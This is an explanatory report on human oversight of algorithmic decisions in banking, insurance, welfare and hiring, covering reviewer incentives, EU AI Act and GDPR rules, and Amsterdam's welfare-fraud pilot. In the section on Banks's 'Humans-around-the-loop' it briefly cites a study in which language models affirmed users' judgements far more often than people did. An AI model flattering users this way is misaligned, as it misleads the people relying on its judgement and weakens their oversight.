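Banks have long relied on models that no loan officer could check from a single loan file. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which asked banks to guard against both faulty models and the misuse of sound ones. Its main principle was "effective challenge", meaning that informed and objective people examine a model critically and can get it changed. The regulators thought this depended on those people's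 incentives, competence and influence.

| Control | What the regulators asked of banks in 2011 | How an insurer could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the models in use, in development and recently retired | List every system that affects a claim, including simple matching rules |
| Independent validation | Have people who neither built nor use the model test its logic, data and results | Have doctors outside the claims department decide a sample of claims afresh |
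| Limits on use | Keep the model to the purposes for which it has been tested | Forbid staff to use a care-planning tool to decide payment |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with outcomes and analyse overrides | Track errors and overrides for each type of claim |
| Audit | Check that developers, users and validators do their jobs | Check whether validators have ever delayed or blocked a system |

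The regulators treated overrides as information about the model. If staff override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the bank should consider rebuilding it. The Polish managers who forbade overrides lost this information.

Banks often divide the work into "three lines of defence": the people who use a model, a separate risk team, and internal audit. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that banks are adapting this structure to generative AI, and that its lessons also apply in media, retail and telecommunications. Accenture sells advice on the subject, so his account is not independent evidence that the approach works. The 2011 guidance predates today's language models, so a bank should check the regulators' current text before relying on its details.

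There is little public evidence on how well model-risk management prevents harm, partly because bank examiners' findings are confidential. One well-known failure began in January 2012, when JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring how much one of its investment units might lose. The method relied on a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The unit's trades went on to lose more than $6 billion, and the model contributed only by helping to hide the danger. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers, who were meant to be independent, had been hurried by pressure from the unit.

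The approach has another weakness outside banking. A bank loses its own money when its system approves loans to people who can't repay, so it has a strong reason to find that fault. It loses much less when it wrongly refuses a good borrower, and an insurer may gain from a wrongful refusal. Validators who check only whether a system serves the company could approve one that harms its customers.

### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

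In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green first asks whether an agency should use the system at all. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He found that the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who will check the output.

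Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before deploying the system. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. The agency couldn't present human reviewers as a safeguard without evidence that they catch the system's errors.

Public attitudes give some support to the second part of his argument. Johann Laux, co-author of the definitions of "gate" and "switch", said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively. This doesn't prove that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, which would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such rules.

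Green asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting. He doesn't claim that it never works, so his argument is compatible with the fact that people sometimes catch errors. For example, child-protection screeners in Allegheny County recognised many risk scores that were too low.

A more serious objection is that the current process may be worse than the algorithm. In the bail study, most judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. If an agency has to justify adopting a system but never has to justify keeping its current process, the faults of that process will continue to harm people. The agency could address this objection by testing the system and the current process against the same outcomes before choosing between them.

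Approval in advance also can't reveal problems that develop later. A system may pass every test and then drift, or reviewers who were attentive during a trial may become careless after a year. The agency would need to renew its justification with data from actual use. A written justification only helps if someone can reject it. Officials went ahead with Robodebt despite hearing serious doubts about whether it was legal.

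The EDPS reaches a conclusion similar to Green's. It holds that organisations should not use human oversight to compensate for a defective system, and that public bodies should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than add a reviewer.

### Who takes the blame?

When a system causes harm, people tend to blame the person nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control can likewise absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it.

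The crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had removed or neglected most of the safeguards against inattention, but the operator had also broken the company's rule on phone use. The idea of a crumple zone gives investigators a reason to ask how much control she had and who had decided that, though it doesn't settle how much blame she deserved.

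The same question applies to a doctor whose signature appears on thousands of denials. She shares the responsibility if she could have read the files and chose not to, but if her employer gave her 3,000 files a day, her signature mainly makes the employer's decision look like hers. The EDPS recommends that, after a missed warning, an organisation examine its procedures, alert thresholds and workload before asking why the operator failed to act.

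### Distrust and cooperation

Laux offers a way to design oversight without relying on anyone's good intentions. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows from the theory of democracy, in which citizens can trust a government partly because its institutions assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. He applies the same assumption to overseers. The EDPS sets out his six principles, which an insurer could follow like this:

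- **Justification:** it publishes its reasons for using the system and the results it expects.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors serve for two years and then move on, before they grow too close to the claims department.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide whether to suspend the system.
- **Limited competence:** the team that validates the system has no say over claims targets.
- **Accountability:** customers can challenge both the refusal and the quality of the review in court.
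- **Transparency:** it reports how many errors reviewers catch and whether they use AI to find them.

These measures can limit the damage that one careless or biased person does, but they work less well when the whole organisation shares the bias. A panel of five managers who all want to reduce payments may be no better than one, and the EDPS warns that biased norms within an organisation could defeat the scheme. Laux describes the scheme as scaffolding on which people can build trustworthy local arrangements.

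Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, puts more weight on cooperation, arguing that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. On this view, a radiologist's expertise depends on where she works, because she maintains it by discussing hard cases, hearing criticism and learning what the developers changed.

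Banks fears that AI will reduce these exchanges, because someone with a confident answer on the screen may not ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. That study doesn't show that overseers consult each other less, so this part of her argument remains a prediction. A hospital could test it by counting second opinions before and after introducing an AI tool.

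If she is right, an organisation that allows time only for reading files has understaffed the job. In the example above, six reviewers could just about read 400 claims a day but would have almost no time to discuss any of them. The two approaches can also conflict. Auditors who rotate every two years stay independent, but they have less time to learn whom to ask and what the developers' explanations leave out.

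### Controls that protect a reviewer's judgement

The most direct control is a cap on caseload. An insurer can time experienced reviewers who have no target to meet, and use the results to limit how many cases each reviewer handles a day. It also needs a rule for busy days. If 600 claims arrive and the reviewers can read only 400 carefully, the insurer has to pay the rest without review, delay them or bring in more staff. If it hasn't decided in advance which to do, the reviewers will probably read faster.

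Separation of duties means that the people who benefit from a decision don't check it. For example, the manager responsible for the cost of claims shouldn't set the reviewers' targets or choose which decisions to audit. The four-eyes principle, a stricter version, requires a second person to confirm an important decision.

The effect of a second reviewer depends on which decisions she sees. The earlier insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct decisions, so reviewing every claim raised its errors from 4,000 to 6,400. Suppose a second reviewer has to agree before any change takes effect, and she judges the claim without seeing the first reviewer's reasons.

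| | One reviewer | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| Errors created | 4,800 | 240 |
| Errors left | 6,400 | 2,800 |

The second reviewer sees only the 7,200 claims that the first wants to change, which takes 360 hours at three minutes each. This second check makes full review useful instead of harmful, but that result depends on the two reviewers making independent mistakes. If the second confirms half of the first's wrong changes because the same files mislead them both, 4,960 errors remain and the insurer would do better with no review.

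Reviewers also need the authority to put a decision on hold without asking their manager, and an honest override must not count against them. The EDPS notes that people won't use their power if they fear the consequences, particularly when the system may later prove right.

An escalation route gives people without that authority a way to reach someone who has it. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes the traffic light system German banks use for loan applications. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst to decide. Front-desk staff can't change a green or red result themselves. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until he spoke to a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually.

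That applicant was lucky the adviser asked. A formal route would specify who answers, by when, and whether the refusal is on hold until then. It also needs its own staff. If reviewers escalate 5% of 400 claims a day and each takes 15 minutes, answering them takes five hours of staff time a day.

### Checking approvals as well as overrides

Many organisations scrutinise overrides but not approvals, because overrides depart from the normal process. This gives reviewers a reason to approve even when they have doubts. Suppose a reviewer believes that a refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. Her manager checks half of all overrides, but learns of a wrongful refusal only if the customer appeals, which happens 5% of the time. The chance that the manager finds her at fault is 30% if she overrides the refusal, compared with 2% if she approves it.

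Yet she should override if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment. The insurer can bring her interests closer to the customer's by checking random samples of approvals and overrides at the same rate and weighting each mistake by the harm it does. For each case checked, approving then counts an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 against her, and overriding counts 0.6.

Approval rates and override counts are both poor measures of the quality of approvals. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To tell whether the officers were checking the tool, an auditor would have to look at what they did when it was wrong.

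Incident reporting passes what individual reviewers notice to the people who look for patterns. Reviewers will stop reporting if nothing happens or if their reports are used against them, so the organisation should tell them what it changed and keep reports out of their performance reviews.

### Where the controls fail

An organisation can adopt all of these controls on paper and still give nobody the power to change anything. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux describes an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of instructions about bias and errors, then ticks a box to record that she has been instructed. To find out whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test how she uses them, which Laux concedes is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to check whether anyone has ever used their power to intervene. If a committee hasn't delayed, restricted or suspended a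 single system in five years, either all the systems were sound or the committee isn't doing its job.

Adding people can also spread responsibility until nobody feels responsible. The first reviewer may take less care because a second will check, and the second may assume the first has read the file. HIIG found that no person or institution in the German lending process had a complete view of it, which made it hard to see how the parts were connected. The organisation can reduce this risk by naming one person who must decide whether the system keeps running and explain that decision afterwards.

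Cost is harder to fix, because the organisation pays for oversight while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a six-minute review costs an insurer $6, a wrongful refusal does $500 of harm to a customer and a wrongful payment costs the insurer $100. With the same error rate and reviewers as before, reviewing a refusal spares customers an average of $12 in harm and costs the insurer an average of $4.80 in wrongful payments. The review is worth doing, because the $12 benefit exceeds the total cost of $10.80. But the insurer pays that $10.80, plus the valid claims it would otherwise have refused, and gets none of the $12 unless customers leave, sue or complain to a regulator.

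## Do laws ask for a person within the process, a person above it, or a better process?

An insurer has little reason to pay for enough reviews when its customers get most of the benefit. Lawmakers can respond by restricting fully automated decisions, by requiring that someone be able to intervene, or by regulating how organisations build, test and document their systems. Most laws combine these approaches.

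The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on a better process, with a person above it. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending, welfare and medicine. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties and changed some of the Act's rules on data, but left the articles on risk management, logs, human oversight and deployers' duties unchanged.

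### Design comes before oversight

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to deal with the system's risks in a set order. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

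If a hiring tool transcribes some accents badly and then scores the transcripts, its provider should, under Article 9, improve the transcription if it can before asking managers to look out for unfairly low scores. Article 14 follows the same order, treating human oversight as particularly important for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test their systems. Providers must address where the data came from, how it was labelled and what they assume it measures. For personal data, they must also consider why it was originally collected. These questions could have exposed the use of medical costs as a proxy for medical need, or of billing codes to identify sepsis, but only if somebody had challenged the answers.

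The Omnibus also makes it easier to compare results between groups. Before, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Deployers and the providers of other systems can now do so too, if it is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. However, the new permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

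Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. An employer that judges its recruits after a year would need to keep its logs longer to find out whether the system had ranked applicants well. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specifically require a record of what a reviewer decided, why, or how long she looked. An organisation could therefore have complete system logs and still be unable to estimate what share of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

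### A person who can step in

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to enable their overseers to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every decision. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 calls for an effective switch, not just a gate. A well-prepared supervisor may then protect people better than a reviewer who approves everything.

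The article gives less support to their broader claim that oversight is always a supervisory role. It expressly covers systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, and those people often act as gates. It also contains one rule that plainly creates a gate. The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by using station cameras to compare passers-by with a list of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

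The word "separately" matters as much as the number of checkers because, as with the insurer's paired reviewers, a second checker adds much less if she repeats the first one's mistakes. The rule also covers only the matches the system makes, so nobody checks the faces it failed to match.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match could do serious harm in these areas. When the police search recorded material after the event, Article 26 still forbids them to make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

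Article 26 also requires deployers in general to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

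### When do these duties start?

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Annex III includes systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess people for public benefits. The head-scan tool is a medical device, so it would normally fall under the later date. A private insurer's claims system may not be high-risk, because the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

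Many older systems will escape the duties for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that this exemption extends to new copies of the same model. A provider that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to new employers in 2029, and neither the provider nor the employers would have the high-risk duties. This gives the provider a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the tool safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

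For products, the Commission can also limit particular duties, including human oversight, where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. It cannot limit the duties in Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the tool.

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. They were still late in July 2026, and the Omnibus gives the delay as a reason for postponing the duties. The new starting dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready by then. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI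 but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this duty for neglecting the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, accountability and the working environment. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, and a provider might think a printed warning is enough. Physicians followed ChatGPT's faulty advice even after a 20-hour course on AI, which suggests that a warning would achieve little.

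The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval doesn't show that automation bias caused it. Restaging the oversight as an experiment would often cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. In one example, a provider treats a hiring result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Interviewing one more woman would have removed the gap, and the overseer may still judge the process fair. If the overseer accepts the result, nobody can easily tell whether she deferred to the system or used good judgement.

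Another objection is that the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. A provider could reduce its legal risk by making the system flag its outputs as uncertain so often that people override it too much. If the system is accurate, these overrides could easily cause more errors than they prevent.

The best reply is that awareness is only one of several requirements. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and it mentions interface design. When providers reduce risks under Article 9, they must consider the context of use and the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the people overseeing the system have competence, authority and support. Read together, these articles cover the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue for reading the duty this way, which would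 require both providers and deployers to take measures that work.

This reply is a sound reading of the text, but it doesn't solve the enforcement problem. Suppose an employer gives one recruiter 400 applications a day. She may have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, but the article doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that she lacks the "necessary support". The employer could answer that the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

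A standard could settle such disputes by requiring a deployer to justify its caseloads. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They relied on standards partly because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely soon. The EU amended the Act a year later and left the wording on automation bias unchanged.

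### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

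Baum and Laux read the main rule as requiring a gate, and point out that a reviewer who rubber-stamps the output could satisfy its wording. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this can hold even if someone at the lender has real power to decide otherwise.

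The judgment leaves open how a court should measure the score's influence. A high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question, as it did not for the Spanish police officers who used VioGén. The German bank advisers who cannot change a red result themselves would add little human judgement to a refusal.

Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. A lender might appoint an excellent supervisor who can stop its system at any time, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. But if the system grants and refuses loans unless the supervisor intervenes, most of its decisions are still solely automated, and the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender whose system defers some cases to a person also needs an exception for the cases the system decides alone.

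Article 22 also covers simpler technology than the AI Act does. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act, but this made no difference to the Court. Article 22 could likewise apply to a formula like Robodebt's if an EU agency used it, although the AI Act probably wouldn't.

The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewording it so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The existing text applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

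### Britain, California and US federal agencies

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It allows most such decisions, even significant ones, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data. The Act makes the extent of profiling relevant to whether involvement is meaningful, but leaves much of the test to guidance, later regulations and the courts.

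California's privacy regulator has set a more exact test for human involvement in significant decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The person must know how to interpret the tool's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A doctor who signs denials at 1.2 seconds each could hardly review other information. If a business meets all three conditions, its tool doesn't count as automated decision technology and the special duties don't apply. Otherwise the business must give notice, explain its use of the tool on request and let people opt out, though in many cases it can offer an appeal to a person instead of the opt-out.

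Both tests give organisations a reason to make human review real, but also to exaggerate it. A business that convinces the regulator its reviewers are genuinely involved avoids duties that would help people find out about the system and challenge it.

US federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a route of appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

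| Law | Where it places a person | Other means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly above the process; two people within it for remote biometric identification | Duties on design, data, testing and logs | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Within the process, or available afterwards under some exceptions | Limits on when organisations may automate | Applies since 2018 |
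| UK Act of 2025 | Available to people who ask | Notice and a right to contest | New rules on automated decisions apply since February 2026 |
| California's regulations | Within the process, or on appeal | Notice, explanation and opt-out | In force since January 2026; businesses have until January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Above the process, and on appeal | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

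### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A law that requires a person makes little sense as a way to reduce errors where reviewers add more errors than they remove. But people may have other reasons to want a human to decide, even a less accurate one.

One reason to involve a person is dignity. A woman who loses her benefits may feel wronged even by a correct decision if nobody considered her circumstances. Another reason is to give her a hearing with somebody who can change their mind, where she can add facts or argue that a rule should not apply to her. She may also want someone to be answerable, so that they must give her reasons and accept the consequences if those reasons are bad.

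The appeal to accuracy is also incomplete in court. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but no later event shows that a three-year sentence was the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the AI Act may name only automation bias because its drafters preferred to protect human autonomy, even if that meant accepting some human errors.

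Extra errors from human review harm particular people. If a tired reviewer refuses a patient's valid claim, the patient may not be comforted that a human made the decision. The number of extra errors worth accepting for a human hearing probably depends on what is at stake, and people will disagree about it. The case for a human decision is stronger for a prison sentence than for a $20 refund.

These reasons also don't justify having someone sign every output. A reviewer who approves a refusal without opening the file gives the customer no hearing and can't explain the decision. A right to be heard on request would serve the customer better. If an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, half-hour hearings for everyone would take 5,000 hours, while hearings for the 5% who ask would take 250. But people who are ill, busy or unaware of the right may not ask, so the insurer might offer a hearing unprompted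 when a refusal would do the most harm.

Hearing a customer's case and answering for the system may require different people. If a system refuses 10,000 customers, the reviewer who hears one of them can explain and reverse that refusal, but the manager who bought the system and set its threshold is the one who can answer for the other 9,999 refusals.

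## How do prevention and override compare, and how can oversight be tested?

A hearing can correct a wrongful refusal, but the customer would rather the insurer had paid the claim initially. Long before AI, factories also had to choose between preventing harm and catching it. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, ranks five ways of protecting workers from most to least effective. The right-hand column below roughly translates them to an insurer's claims system.

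| Level | In a workplace | In a claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Stop automating refusals |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Replace an unreliable source of data |
| Engineering controls | Put up barriers or ventilation | Cap payments and hold unusual batches of refusals |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and give them rest breaks | Train reviewers and limit their caseloads |
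| Protective equipment | Issue hard hats and respirators | Have a reviewer catch what is left |

According to the CDC, the top three levels work better because they control the danger "without significant human interaction". Training and respirators need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act similarly puts design before training.

The CDC adds that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but can be the hardest to fit into an existing one. This may explain why so many organisations rely on reviewers. An insurer that has already bought a claims system can add a reviewer next week, but correcting the data could take a year.

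### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

Factory managers usually know which of their chemicals are toxic, but the designers of an AI system can't list every way it might fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, accepts that developers should eliminate hazards first, but warns that this may not always be possible with such complex systems. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes early evidence suggesting that filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of complex fields of science and engineering, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If so, developers can't use a control's place in the hierarchy to predict how well it will work, and have to measure its effectiveness.

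A claims system is much simpler than those models, but its designers can still overlook a fault. In Allegheny County, a technical error that nobody had planned for gave the child-protection tool wrong family histories, but screeners still noticed many of the scores that were too low.

Another difference makes reliance on people look worse. A reviewer has less reason to take care than a worker who wears a respirator, because the worker breathes the fumes herself if she takes it off, while a skipped file harms a customer the reviewer will never meet.

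Elimination also works differently for AI systems. A factory that stops using a chemical ends its workers' exposure to it, but an insurer that stops using an AI system still needs people to decide the claims, and they make mistakes too. The CDC tells employers to compare the risks of a substitute with those of the thing it replaces, and an organisation that goes back to human decisions should do the same.

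### Fair and unfair advice

If reviewers corrected a system's biases, it would matter little whether the system was biased. The European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers do this in the experiment that the EDPS cites, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return, which stood in for repaying a debt.

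The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI's inputs were gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI had the same inputs except gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals made every decision themselves, but 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

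| Advice | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No bias either way | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

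Although the professionals followed the advice only loosely, it was enough to turn a bias against men into a bias against women. Scepticism protects applicants only if people resist bad advice more than good advice, and these professionals resisted both equally.

The fair AI did better on gender, but it could not remove the professionals' own bias. Before choosing, Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones. People's stated preferences affected their choices equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. In later interviews, participants said they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, as part of a shift from individual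 overseers to a system that addresses both human and AI bias.

The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. The professionals didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination, but they may have reduced it, since obeying the AI strictly would have favoured men more. Adding up numbers is also a poor stand-in for a job. The "fair" AI was fair only in that it ignored two facts about each applicant. It still used income, which can differ between men and women, just as the hospital software that ignored race still used medical costs.

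### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam put far more work into prevention. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Wrongly flagging an application harms the applicant even if the city later pays the benefit, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council got some variables removed, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were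 fraudulent.

People would also check the model's output. In the government's public register of algorithms, the city promised that one employee would confirm each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the decision (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*). It planned to train staff to resist automation bias.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of past applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the model's first version.

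| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. A model that wrongly flags anybody can't treat two groups equally on all four measures if one group has more applications that deserve investigation. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

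On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. The city corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other biases, and Lighthouse Reports found that the bias against full-time parents grew.

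The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The reversed bias is harder to explain than the extra flags, which probably arose because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

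Some of the gap may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. Chance could easily explain the model wrongly flagging 10% of men and 12.2% of women, but it would be unlikely to explain rates of 30% and 36.6%. The project's manager said only that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and his team wanted about 12 more months of testing.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided otherwise and stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

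Prevention did not work here, and the staff who checked each flag could not have found the new bias by reviewing files one at a time. The city found it by counting wrong flags in each group during a limited pilot, and an official with the authority to stop the model did so.

He could do so easily because caseworkers could still screen applications themselves. But the city's tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups that fared worse in the pilot. The published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear whether applicants are better off without the model.

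### What prevention and review achieve together

The insurer's system gets 4,000 of its 100,000 claims wrong, and reviewing the 10,000 flagged claims cuts this to 3,200. If the insurer instead corrects its data and the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, the system gets 3,000 wrong.

| | Errors before review | Fixed by reviewers | Created by reviewers | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,000 | – | – | 4,000 |
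| Targeted review only | 4,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Better data only | 3,000 | – | – | 3,000 |
| Both | 3,000 | 900 | 425 | 2,525 |

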